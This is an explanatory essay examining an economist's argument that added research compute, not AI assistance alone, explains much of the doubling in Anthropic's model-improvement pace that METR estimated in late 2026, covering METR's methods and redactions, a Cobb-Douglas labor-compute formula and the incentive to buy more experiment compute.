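# How much of Anthropic's research acceleration comes from research compute

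## What does the post dispute in METR's report?

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving those models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing research work inside Anthropic. Three weeks later the economist Karthik Tadepalli argued that AI's share is less than half. Tadepalli thinks METR attributed to AI some of the speed-up that came from additional research compute, the computing power a lab uses to run experiments that test its researchers' ideas. The argument is that when researchers become more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

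### The report, the post and their reception

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a group based in Berkeley, California. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it is best known for a chart that ranks models by the length of the programming tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human programmer would need. GPT-3.5 could finish tasks of about 30 seconds, and in August 2025 GPT-5 could finish tasks of three hours.

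METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, 2026. Anthropic let METR see internal data but kept the right to redact anything non-public. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the 80%. The two organizations had worked together before. METR (2026) disclosed in its September summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, that it did the work under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text.

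Tadepalli is a research scholar at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies the governance of AI. He holds a PhD in economics from UC Berkeley and works on the economic effects of advanced AI, according to GovAI's profile page *Karthik Tadepalli*. He argues as an economist, treating Anthropic as a firm deciding how much of each input to buy. After writing an explainer of METR's report on his own blog, he posted *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) on November 28 on LessWrong, a public forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk and other topics. The post attributes much of the acceleration to research compute, which he calls "R&D compute", but not necessarily most of it, because although he puts AI's share below half, some of the remainder has other causes. He doesn't deny that Anthropic sped up or that AI helped.

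Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less moved because he had expected something like it. He was surprised mainly that so many others, including METR's own staff, had not. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The press covered the report within a day. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence for it.

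Tadepalli's post got far less attention. A saved copy of its LessWrong page shows a vote score of 3 and one comment, though these numbers are a poor guide to whether the argument is right. Barlark, a website of AI-written articles, published a summary the same day, *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026). No reply from METR or Anthropic is known. The Roots of Progress Institute's page *Karthik Tadepalli* lists the post among the essays on his Substack newsletter, so some readers will have seen it there.

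### How a lab makes a better model

A lab can improve its models in two ways. It can use more training compute, the computing power used in the runs that produce the finished models. Or it can find better algorithms, data and methods, so that the same training compute yields a better model. This second way is usually called software progress.

Cotra describes a model's capabilities in terms of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. Anthropic has sometimes called these gains "compute multipliers". If a year's discoveries make each unit of training compute three times as effective, and the lab also uses four times as many units, the new model will be about as good as one trained with last year's methods on twelve times last year's compute.

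Better algorithms account for part of software progress, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, raises the possibility in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of it comes from better data. It adds that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, software progress and training compute are harder to separate than multiplying them suggests, because a lab would get the full benefit of an old discovery only when it scaled up. Epoch AI also warns that estimates of the speed of software progress are very uncertain, and that relaxing some of their assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

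Most ideas about how to train a model are hard to judge by thinking alone, so researchers test them. If a researcher proposes a new way of filtering the training text, for example, someone writes the code, and the team trains one small model with the change and another without it, then compares the two. Changes that help go on to larger trials, and those that still help at scale go into the next big training run. All the trials before that run use research compute.

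Tadepalli argues, roughly, that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running on it. For example, a team might produce ten ideas a month and have enough compute to test all ten. If AI tools let the same people come up with twenty ideas and write the code for all of them, the team would need twice the compute to test them all. With the same compute, it would gain something by testing only the ten most promising, though probably much less than a doubling. A manager who saw untested ideas piling up would want to move more chips to research, and Tadepalli's case depends on the expectation that Anthropic's managers did so.

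Those chips can also be used for training or for serving, which means running the finished model every time a customer asks it something. A sandwich shop faces a similar choice with its ovens. The staff can use them to bake small trial loaves that test a new recipe (research compute), bake a full batch of a successful recipe (training compute), or toast slices for customers (serving). An oven full of trial loaves can't toast anyone's sandwich, although the owner can always pay for another oven.

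The distinction matters because METR directly addressed one of these uses, training. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic may still have been running many more experiments, a possibility Tadepalli takes up. Anthropic treats its compute allocation as something outsiders should be able to follow. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes that allocation as one of three measurements, along with how much of the research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

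### Faster researchers and faster research

Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of researchers. Writers define it in slightly different ways, and loose definitions cause confusion. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers an exact definition. AI gives Anthropic a "4x serial labor acceleration" if the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI tools but could work four hours for every hour that passed, equally well and without burning out. The speed-up has to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift in the same way and warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, because ten people never do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one.

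AI can greatly increase researchers' output while speeding up research only modestly. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gave an example in July, in an analysis that some colleagues disagree with. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's working time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, Kwa's simplest model converts that eightfold rise into a 2.83-fold uplift, which Kwa defines as the increase in the researcher's total effective output. Research also needs compute, and under a rule of thumb that Kwa borrows for combining labor and compute, a 2.83-fold uplift with no extra compute speeds up R&D as a whole by a factor of only 1.77.

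By the same rule of thumb, if research compute had also grown 2.83-fold, R&D as a whole would have gone 2.83 times as fast. Someone who saw only that final figure could easily credit all of the speedup to AI, even though AI without the added compute would have made R&D only 1.77 times as fast. The size of this effect at Anthropic depends on how much compute the company actually added.

### Pace, acceleration and why the cause matters

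Both percentages describe acceleration, which is a rise in the pace of progress over an earlier pace. Suppose a lab's models gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and then, one year, 20. The pace is now 20 points a year. The acceleration is the additional 10. To say that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is to say that it accounts for 8 of those 10 points, which makes 40% of the year's total progress. At less than half, AI accounts for fewer than 5 of the 10, or under a quarter of the total. (Counting in points is a simplification. Where causes multiply each other, as labor and compute do, there is more than one defensible way to divide the result.)

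Labs have added chips and hired people every year, while ideas have become harder to find as researchers used up the easy ones. In Cotra's account, the growth in labor and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Research compute growing at its usual rate therefore cannot explain an acceleration, so Tadepalli's argument requires Anthropic to have expanded its research compute faster than it used to.

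METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in autumn 2026, and Lorica notes that METR thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Tadepalli's summary attributes 80% of the acceleration over the past year to AI, which is slightly broader than METR's claim.

Two labs that made the same progress over one year can have very different prospects for the next, depending on what sped them up. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers possible causes of an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind. The company might have put an unusually large amount of compute into one round of training, which would bring future capabilities forward, but it could not keep increasing its spending at that rate. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive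 that progress was now three times as fast, which would be the start of a feedback loop. Todd did not think at the time that such a loop explained the jump.

People worry about METR's finding because of a feedback loop in which better models speed up researchers, who then build still better models sooner. Cotra considers it a reasonable default to expect this speed-up to keep growing as models improve. If Tadepalli is right, better models still make researchers more productive, but the lab gets the full benefit only when it finds enough chips to test their ideas. It must either spend money on more chips or take them from training and paying customers. Governments can also count and limit chips more easily than good ideas, and Tadepalli concludes that his result favors rules that restrict research compute.

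Anthropic also has a stake in the attribution, because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra reads the policy, a doubling of the pace meets that threshold only if it is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. This test is hard to apply to chips that, on Tadepalli's own account, Anthropic added because AI had made its researchers more productive, since they are both an increase in compute and a result of AI.

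## How did METR estimate the acceleration and AI's share of it?

METR measured the acceleration by comparing how fast benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025. It could only make an informed guess about AI's share, after its staff interviewed Anthropic's researchers and studied internal data, much of which Anthropic kept out of the published report. Tadepalli disputes only the guess about AI's share.

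### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a small team at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

METR lists the data in more detail in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It saw figures on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and on reinforcement learning, in which the model later practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. It also saw training compute by domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR does not list compute for experiments separately, although some of the other figures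 may have covered it. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it depended heavily on numbers Anthropic produced.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published while METR was still at work, explains the reasoning behind the arrangement. Evaluators get deep access to internal information and publish their evidence and conclusions, because Anthropic does not want to publish all of the material itself. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as examples of commercially sensitive material, but those are the facts an outsider would most want in order to judge Tadepalli's argument.

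METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

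That makes METR's independence important. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

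Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Tadepalli cares about a different division, between experiments, training and serving customers. Still, the check might have given outsiders some view of how Anthropic allocates its chips, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR's report does not verify that allocation.

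### Measuring the pace

A single benchmark is a poor measure of several years of progress because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, based on which models did well on which tests. Models from 2024 and 2026 can then have comparable scores even if no single test suits both, provided that enough tests and models in between connect them. AECI is Anthropic's own version of this index.

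METR compared how fast AECI scores rose in two periods, from March 2024 to October 2025 and from October 2025 onward. It estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the second period, which means that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in a single year.

The main figures, from Bot Mutiny's and Mowshowitz's accounts, are these:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
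|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, before the latest internal models | about 1.7x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from having few models whose scores scatter around the trend. It assumes that METR chose the right analysis. Changing the analysis gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end of that range is well below the interval and would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

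The 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations for why including other developers' models lowers the result. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison could understate its gains. Only the first explanation gives much reason to doubt the 1.9. METR's overall judgment of about twice the old pace implies that it gave the 1.4 limited weight.

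Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its smaller Haiku models. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models also rule out an argument that someone could make from the public models alone, that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and otherwise kept to its usual pace.

Saying that progress doubled on any index of this kind also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom, and nothing outside the index guarantees this. METR mentions the related problem that models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer tests to distinguish the newest models.

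METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model reached it. It calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. For example, a lab could double its pace on programming problems with automatic tests while improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

The overall estimate of about 2x is also a judgment, though better supported than the 80%. METR's staff based it on AECI and the redacted evidence, and not all of them agreed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to most of the staff who worked on the assessment. Another indicator gave a similar acceleration of 1.97, which METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR reviewed that report in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*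 (2026).

Accounts of the report differ slightly on the baseline. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, and Chan and Huamani refer to the pace "a year earlier". METR's own baseline begins in March 2024. The choice matters because any later pace looks faster against a slow baseline. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller than it estimated.

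### The guess of 80 percent

METR called its guess of about 80% substantially uncertain. The guess applies only to the current acceleration, whereas the 1.9x covers the whole period since October 2025, including months when METR thinks other causes mattered more. If the extra progress was spread evenly over the year, and AI caused 40% of it in the first three months and 80% in the remaining nine, AI's share for the whole year would be 70%. The 40% is invented, but any figure below 80% for late 2025 would lower the yearly average.

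AI's share also depends on the size of the acceleration. Suppose the contributions simply add together, Anthropic doubled its pace, and other factors supplied a fifth of the increase, or 0.2 times the old pace. If those factors added the same amount but the true acceleration was only 1.4x, AI would have supplied 0.2 of the additional 0.4, or half. If the true acceleration was 3x, AI's share would be 90%. Doubts about the 1.9x figure are therefore a reason to doubt the 80% figure too, unless the evidence for AI's contribution is independent of the benchmark scores.

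METR may have such evidence, but most readers cannot judge it because, Cotra writes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, because they might separate the effect of better research from that of larger training runs. METR also published no figures for AI's share at individual stages of training, so outsiders cannot check whether, for instance, the gains are largest in the kinds of work where researchers use AI most.

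Some relevant evidence is public. METR had data to support its confidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration, and if it is right, the gains came from software progress. Cotra adds that the human workforce could grow only at about its old rate. With training compute and hiring both near their old trends, AI assistance is a natural candidate for the cause. But this is an argument by elimination, so it must also rule out other causes, such as additional compute for experiments or a good new training method that Anthropic's researchers might have found without AI.

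The employees METR interviewed said AI was changing how they work. Barlark's summary of Tadepalli quotes several of them. One said that people can now try ten ideas and see which succeed. Another said the spread of Claude through the company made it possible to run many more experiments at once. A third was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks are good evidence that AI removed an obstacle, and staff estimates of their own speed-up are high. The remarks are weaker evidence for any particular percentage, since an employee can notice that coding has become easy without knowing how much faster the company's models are improving as a result. They also describe people using more compute than before.

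METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life". Benjamin Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. So in autumn 2026, AI was mainly helping people who still directed the most important work. AI could still have caused 80% of the acceleration, because a tool can greatly speed up a team without contributing any ideas.

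Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was free to publish. He may be right, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Publishing the full report might therefore leave AI's share in dispute, but it would let other people argue about the same evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the complete report.

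### What METR found about compute

According to Barlark, Tadepalli counted only two METR statements that bear on research compute. The first was that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The second was that METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months. Lorica and Mowshowitz report a broader version of this forecast, in which METR found no obvious bottleneck of any kind to further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

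Neither statement specifies how much research compute Anthropic used or how fast that amount had grown. The first would be true even if Anthropic had doubled the chips available for experiments while its training runs stayed on their old trend.

The forecast leaves the same gap. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back everything else, so if Anthropic had bought plenty of chips for experiments, research compute could be a large part of the reason for the faster progress without being a bottleneck. Tadepalli reads the forecast in roughly this way, as true because Anthropic can add research compute when it needs more.

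METR may well have considered the question. Its staff saw far more than they could publish, and the redacted discussion of bottlenecks might contain data on experiments. METR may also have known about additional research compute and counted its effects as AI's, reasoning that researchers would have had little use for it without AI. The published statements do not show which of these is right, and Tadepalli's argument depends on that gap.

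### Earlier jumps that AI did not cause

Two other reasons to be careful about crediting AI don't involve research compute. The first is that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were well above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research rather than help from AI. Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its R&D overall by well under a factor of two. Todd's list of possible explanations was for the same jump in scores.

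Mythos Preview came out about halfway through the year that METR measured, and a single jump at that point can strongly affect the slope of a fitted line. For example, a lab might release models at regular intervals and gain 12 points a year, apart from a one-time discovery halfway through the year that adds 8 points. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would have a slope of 24 points a year, twice the lab's pace both before and after the discovery.

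Anthropic's internal models kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview, which is evidence against that simple explanation. Still, some of the slope since October 2025 probably reflects a gain that Anthropic credited to people. This is consistent with METR's guess about autumn 2026, because researchers then had help from Mythos-class models, while those who built Mythos Preview had only weaker ones. But it would mean that AI's importance rose very quickly, from a minor factor behind the spring's best model to the cause of most of the acceleration about six months later. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether the redacted evidence shows such a rise.

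The second reason for caution is that progress accelerated in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have contributed much to the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of that year. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. So one lab or several can double the pace of progress by finding a better method, without a feedback loop.

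Soon after the report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) used this history to question METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short notes. On nostalgebraist's reading of the data, the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also suddenly doubled and progress then stayed roughly steady. Each company had therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. If the 2025 acceleration had a separate cause, one might have expected the leading models to be improving at about four times the original pace by now, and they are not. nostalgebraist asked why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

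This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI played a role in late 2025. Anthropic's earlier pace was only a little faster than OpenAI's had been before 2024, so doubling it put Anthropic only somewhat ahead of the pace OpenAI had already reached.

This explanation fits the timing less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the slope changed. Something else would have to account for the gap, such as a delay before Anthropic applied the method on a large scale. If the larger scale had required an unusual increase in total training compute, METR would probably have noticed, since it had data on both reinforcement learning and training compute. A better recipe, or a shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, would be harder to rule out this way.

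The data, which nostalgebraist calls sparse and noisy, may also be too thin to distinguish a single change of pace from one that is still under way. If the late-arrival explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should stay near its new pace or slow down as the gains from reasoning training run out. If AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration, as in METR's explanation, further speed-ups are more likely as the models improve.

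## How does the post arrive at less than half for AI?

Tadepalli takes METR's figure of 80% as given and divides it between AI and research compute in the ratio 55 to 45, which leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration. The ratio comes from a formula for how labor and compute combine to produce software progress. He also relies on an economic argument that a lab whose researchers become more productive will want to increase their compute by the same factor.

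### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt proposed the formula in the Redwood Research essay on Claude Mythos Preview. It is the same rule of thumb that turns a 2.83-fold labor uplift into R&D that runs 1.77 times as fast. In full:

pace of software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas model, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed exponent. The constant sets the units and cancels out when comparing the same lab at two different times. The exponents mean that a 1% increase in labor raises the pace by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in research compute raises it by about 0.45%. Larger changes require calculating the powers. Doubling labor multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Doubling both doubles the pace, since 1.46 × 1.37 is 2.

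The two terms multiply, so each input makes the other more valuable. An extra chip adds more progress in a lab with fast researchers than in one with slow researchers, and the whole argument depends on this property.

Labor here means speed rather than headcount, as in Greenblatt's definition of serial labor acceleration. So if AI helps a researcher by doing ten tasks in parallel, the labor term rises by much less than a factor of ten. Tadepalli's term covers all research labor, whether people or AI systems do it.

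Greenblatt's exponents are informed guesses, not fits to data. He introduces them with "I tend to think", says he is uncertain about them, and finds rather different pairs somewhat plausible. He also expects the formula to hold only while the inputs grow by less than about thirtyfold. He needed a rough conversion from Anthropic's reported productivity gain to a pace of progress, and his essay does not derive the 0.55. In Tadepalli's post, the same guess determines how much credit AI gets.

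Greenblatt has a better argument for making the exponents add up to 1. If everyone in a lab works three times as fast and the lab has three times the compute for experiments, a project that used to take three months, including the time spent waiting for results, should take about one month. Research then runs three times as fast, which is the result when the exponents add up to 1. Economists call this property constant returns to scale.

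Greenblatt acknowledges that the argument leaves out two complications. Ideas become harder to find as research advances, so three times the research effort won't keep producing three times the progress for long. And three times as many chips are not quite as good as chips that run three times as fast, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. Greenblatt doubts that the second complication matters much in practice.

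### Why compute would grow as fast as labor

Greenblatt's example left compute unchanged. He estimated that if AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as fast, software progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Cotra made a similar calculation, treating labor and compute as equally important and also assuming that compute grew no faster than before. In her version, a fourfold increase in labor doubled the pace of software progress. Tadepalli himself had shown, in his earlier explainer of METR's report, how AI's effect on labor alone could produce enough acceleration.

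In the new post, Tadepalli drops the assumption that compute stays on its old path. He argues that if AI makes researchers K times as productive, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to increase its research compute K-fold as well.

In textbook economics, a lab buys one more chip for experiments if the extra progress is worth more than the chip costs. Each additional chip adds a little less progress than the one before, because the lab runs its most promising experiments first. The lab stops buying when the next chip is worth only what it costs.

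In Greenblatt's formula, the progress that one more unit of research compute adds is

0.45 × constant × (labor ÷ research compute)^0.55

Labor and compute enter this expression only as the ratio of labor to compute. When AI multiplies labor by K, the ratio rises K-fold, and one more unit of compute becomes worth K^0.55 times its price. The lab then has a reason to buy more compute, which lowers the ratio, and it stops when compute has also grown K-fold and the ratio is back where it started.

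The table shows this calculation for a lab whose researchers have become four times as productive. The calculation assumes the lab had bought just the right amount of compute beforehand.

| Research compute, compared with before | Pace of software progress, compared with before | Value of one more unit of compute, as a multiple of its price |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2.14x | 2.14 |
| 2x | 2.93x | 1.46 |
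| 3x | 3.51x | 1.17 |
| 4x | 4.00x | 1.00 |
| 5x | 4.42x | 0.88 |

If the lab adds no compute, it passes up purchases that would return more than twice what they cost. At double the old amount, another dollar of compute still buys $1.46 worth of progress. At five times, the lab has bought too much, since its last dollar buys only 88 cents' worth.

This reasoning assumes that the price of compute and the value of progress stay constant. A constant price means the lab can get four times as much compute without paying more per unit. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli considers this assumption probably false, and a rising price would reduce the amount of compute the lab adds. The value of progress could also change. The lab should stop buying earlier if its customers would pay little extra for models that improve four times as fast, and it should buy more if falling behind a competitor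 has become more dangerous.

The lab must also be willing to spend more on research overall. With a fixed research budget, the formula has a surprising implication, which is that the lab would add no compute at all. To get the most progress from a fixed sum, it should spend 55% on people and 45% on compute, however productive the people are. So in this model the lab buys more compute because research has become a better investment, and not because it needs to restore a balance between people and chips. A company that suddenly gets several times as much from its research would probably raise the budget, if it could find the money. (If chips are harder to replace with labor than Greenblatt's formula implies, even a lab with a fixed budget would move some money from people to chips.)

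K measures growth beyond the old trend. In an invented example, a lab would have tripled its research compute in a year anyway, and AI doubles its researchers' productivity over the same year. A full adjustment would then require a sixfold increase in research compute, three times two. A lab that was already growing quickly can therefore need a very large expansion.

### From 80 percent to 44

With K = 4 and a full adjustment, the labor term rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and the compute term by 4^0.45, or 1.87. These factors multiply to make software progress four times as fast, but a percentage split needs quantities that add up.

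Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, of which labor contributes 0.762 (55%) and compute 0.624 (45%). These shares match the exponents for any K, because the logarithm of K^0.55 is always 0.55 times the logarithm of K. The split is the same whether AI has made researchers 1.5 times or ten times as productive, so Tadepalli doesn't need to know the labor uplift at Anthropic, estimates of which vary widely.

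Another way to divide the gain is to add the inputs one at a time. If labor rises first, the pace goes from 1 to 2.14 and compute then raises it to 4, so labor accounts for 38% of the increase. If compute rises first, the pace goes from 1 to 1.87 and labor then raises it to 4, so labor accounts for 71%. The logarithmic split doesn't depend on the order, and the 55% it gives labor is almost exactly the average of these two results.

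According to Barlark's summary of the post, Tadepalli applies the split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (0.55 × 80) and 36% to research compute (0.45 × 80). The other 20% remains unexplained. If a lab's pace rises from 10 points a year to 20, AI accounts for 4.4 of the additional 10 points, research compute for 3.6 and other causes for 2.

The formula covers only software progress, whereas METR's 80% refers to the overall improvement of Anthropic's models, which also depends on training compute. Tadepalli can still apply the ratio because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. If METR is right, the whole speed-up came from software.

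The 44% is also uncertain because it depends on METR's guess of 80%. If METR had guessed 60%, the same method would give AI 33%. At 90%, AI would get just under half, and if no other causes had contributed, it would get 55%. AI's share being below half therefore depends partly on METR's judgment that other causes played some role. It also depends on using logarithms to divide the credit. If one credits compute first and labor second, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 51% for K = 2 and 57% for K = 4. With labor first, it would be 37% and 30%. "Less than half" is still a fair description of the model's central result.

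A less obvious assumption is that METR's 80% already includes the effect of any research compute that Anthropic added because of AI. If METR had meant the effect of labor alone, a full adjustment in compute would have contributed another 65%, since compute adds 45 parts for every 55 from labor, and the two together would explain 145% of the acceleration. The total can stay within 100% only if METR counted the compute's effect as AI's, if the 80% is too high, or if Anthropic added much less compute than the model predicts. Barlark reports that Tadepalli's charitable interpretation is the first, in which case he and METR disagree mainly about what should count as due to AI.

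### How much depends on the exact formula

Tadepalli writes that his headline doesn't depend on this specific equation. The proportional growth of compute and the stability of the shares do carry over to other formulas, but the number 55 does not.

Labor and compute grow in proportion if research has constant returns to scale and the price of compute stays constant. Constant returns to scale means that K times the labor and K times the compute give K times the progress. After a lab has scaled up both inputs this way, one more chip makes the same difference as before, because there are as many experiments per chip. If the price hasn't changed, the lab then has no reason to buy more chips or fewer. The relative importance of labor and compute depends on their ratio, which hasn't changed either, so labor's share of the credit stays at whatever it was before AI arrived.

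The main alternative to Cobb-Douglas is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula, which adds a parameter, ρ, for how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where ρ is 0. When ρ is negative, having plenty of one input makes up less for a shortage of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the formula to AI research with ρ = −0.2. With that value and fixed compute, even an unlimited supply of automated researchers can't raise the pace of software progress beyond about 30 times its current level, while under Cobb-Douglas there is no limit.

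In that formula, equal weights on labor and compute produce a ceiling close to Forethought's. With those weights, quadrupling labor at Tadepalli's lab without adding compute makes progress 1.91 times as fast, compared with 2 times under Cobb-Douglas. One more unit of compute is then worth 2.17 times its price, rather than 2 times, so the lab has a somewhat stronger incentive to add compute. It still stops adding compute at four times the old amount, where progress is four times as fast. If the two inputs are followed as they grow together, each accounts for half of that gain.

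The assumption of constant returns matters more. Larger research efforts may waste more work, for instance when teams unknowingly run overlapping experiments. Suppose the exponents were 0.5 and 0.4, so that doubling both inputs made progress only 1.87 times as fast. If AI multiplied labor by four, the lab would increase its compute about 3.2-fold instead of fourfold. Labor's part of the gain would rise to 60%, and AI would get 48% of the whole acceleration, just under half.

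None of this shows that 55% and 45% are the right starting shares for labor and compute. If labor was more important than Greenblatt supposes, AI's share would be higher in every version of the model. Constant returns and a constant price imply only that the old split persists. We need evidence about AI research itself to learn what that split was.

### The evidence in METR's report

Barlark reports that Tadepalli cites METR for support, pointing out that it ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. That is true, but it isn't evidence that research compute grew faster.

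METR's interviews offer more direct support, since some employees described trying more ideas and running more experiments at once, as the model predicts. But more experiments need not mean more total compute. A team that used to test one idea on a medium-sized model could test ten on smaller models with the same allocation. Claude might also reduce the compute each experiment needs by writing more efficient code. The interviews show that researchers had more uses for compute, which is the incentive in Tadepalli's argument, but they don't show how many chips Anthropic gave them.

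The strongest evidence for that incentive comes from the employee who said the remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, and no longer code. In the model, this means labor had grown relative to compute, which made another chip worth more than before. But if Anthropic had already fully adjusted, the ratio would have returned to its old level and compute would be no scarcer than before. Taken literally, then, the remark suggests that the company had not yet added as much compute as the 36% requires.

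This reading of the remark may be too literal. Researchers rarely pay for the chips they use, so they may want more compute even when the company has bought the right amount. An employee who once spent most of the day writing code might also notice a long-standing compute shortage only after coding became easy.

The same remark also mentions ideas, a limit that AI had evidently not removed. If Claude wrote code ten times as fast but did little to help researchers decide what to try, their labor as a whole became much less than ten times as productive. K would then be smaller, and Anthropic would have had reason to buy less extra compute.

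## Did Anthropic's research compute in fact grow faster?

Anthropic's total spending on compute grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, as one would expect if Tadepalli is right. It is much less clear whether compute for experiments did too, because Anthropic's sales grew even faster and customers use the same chips. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so confirming it requires other evidence.

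### How much faster it had to grow

Anthropic was already adding research compute before October 2025, and in Cotra's account such growth helped sustain the earlier pace of research. More compute can therefore explain the acceleration only if it grew faster than usual.

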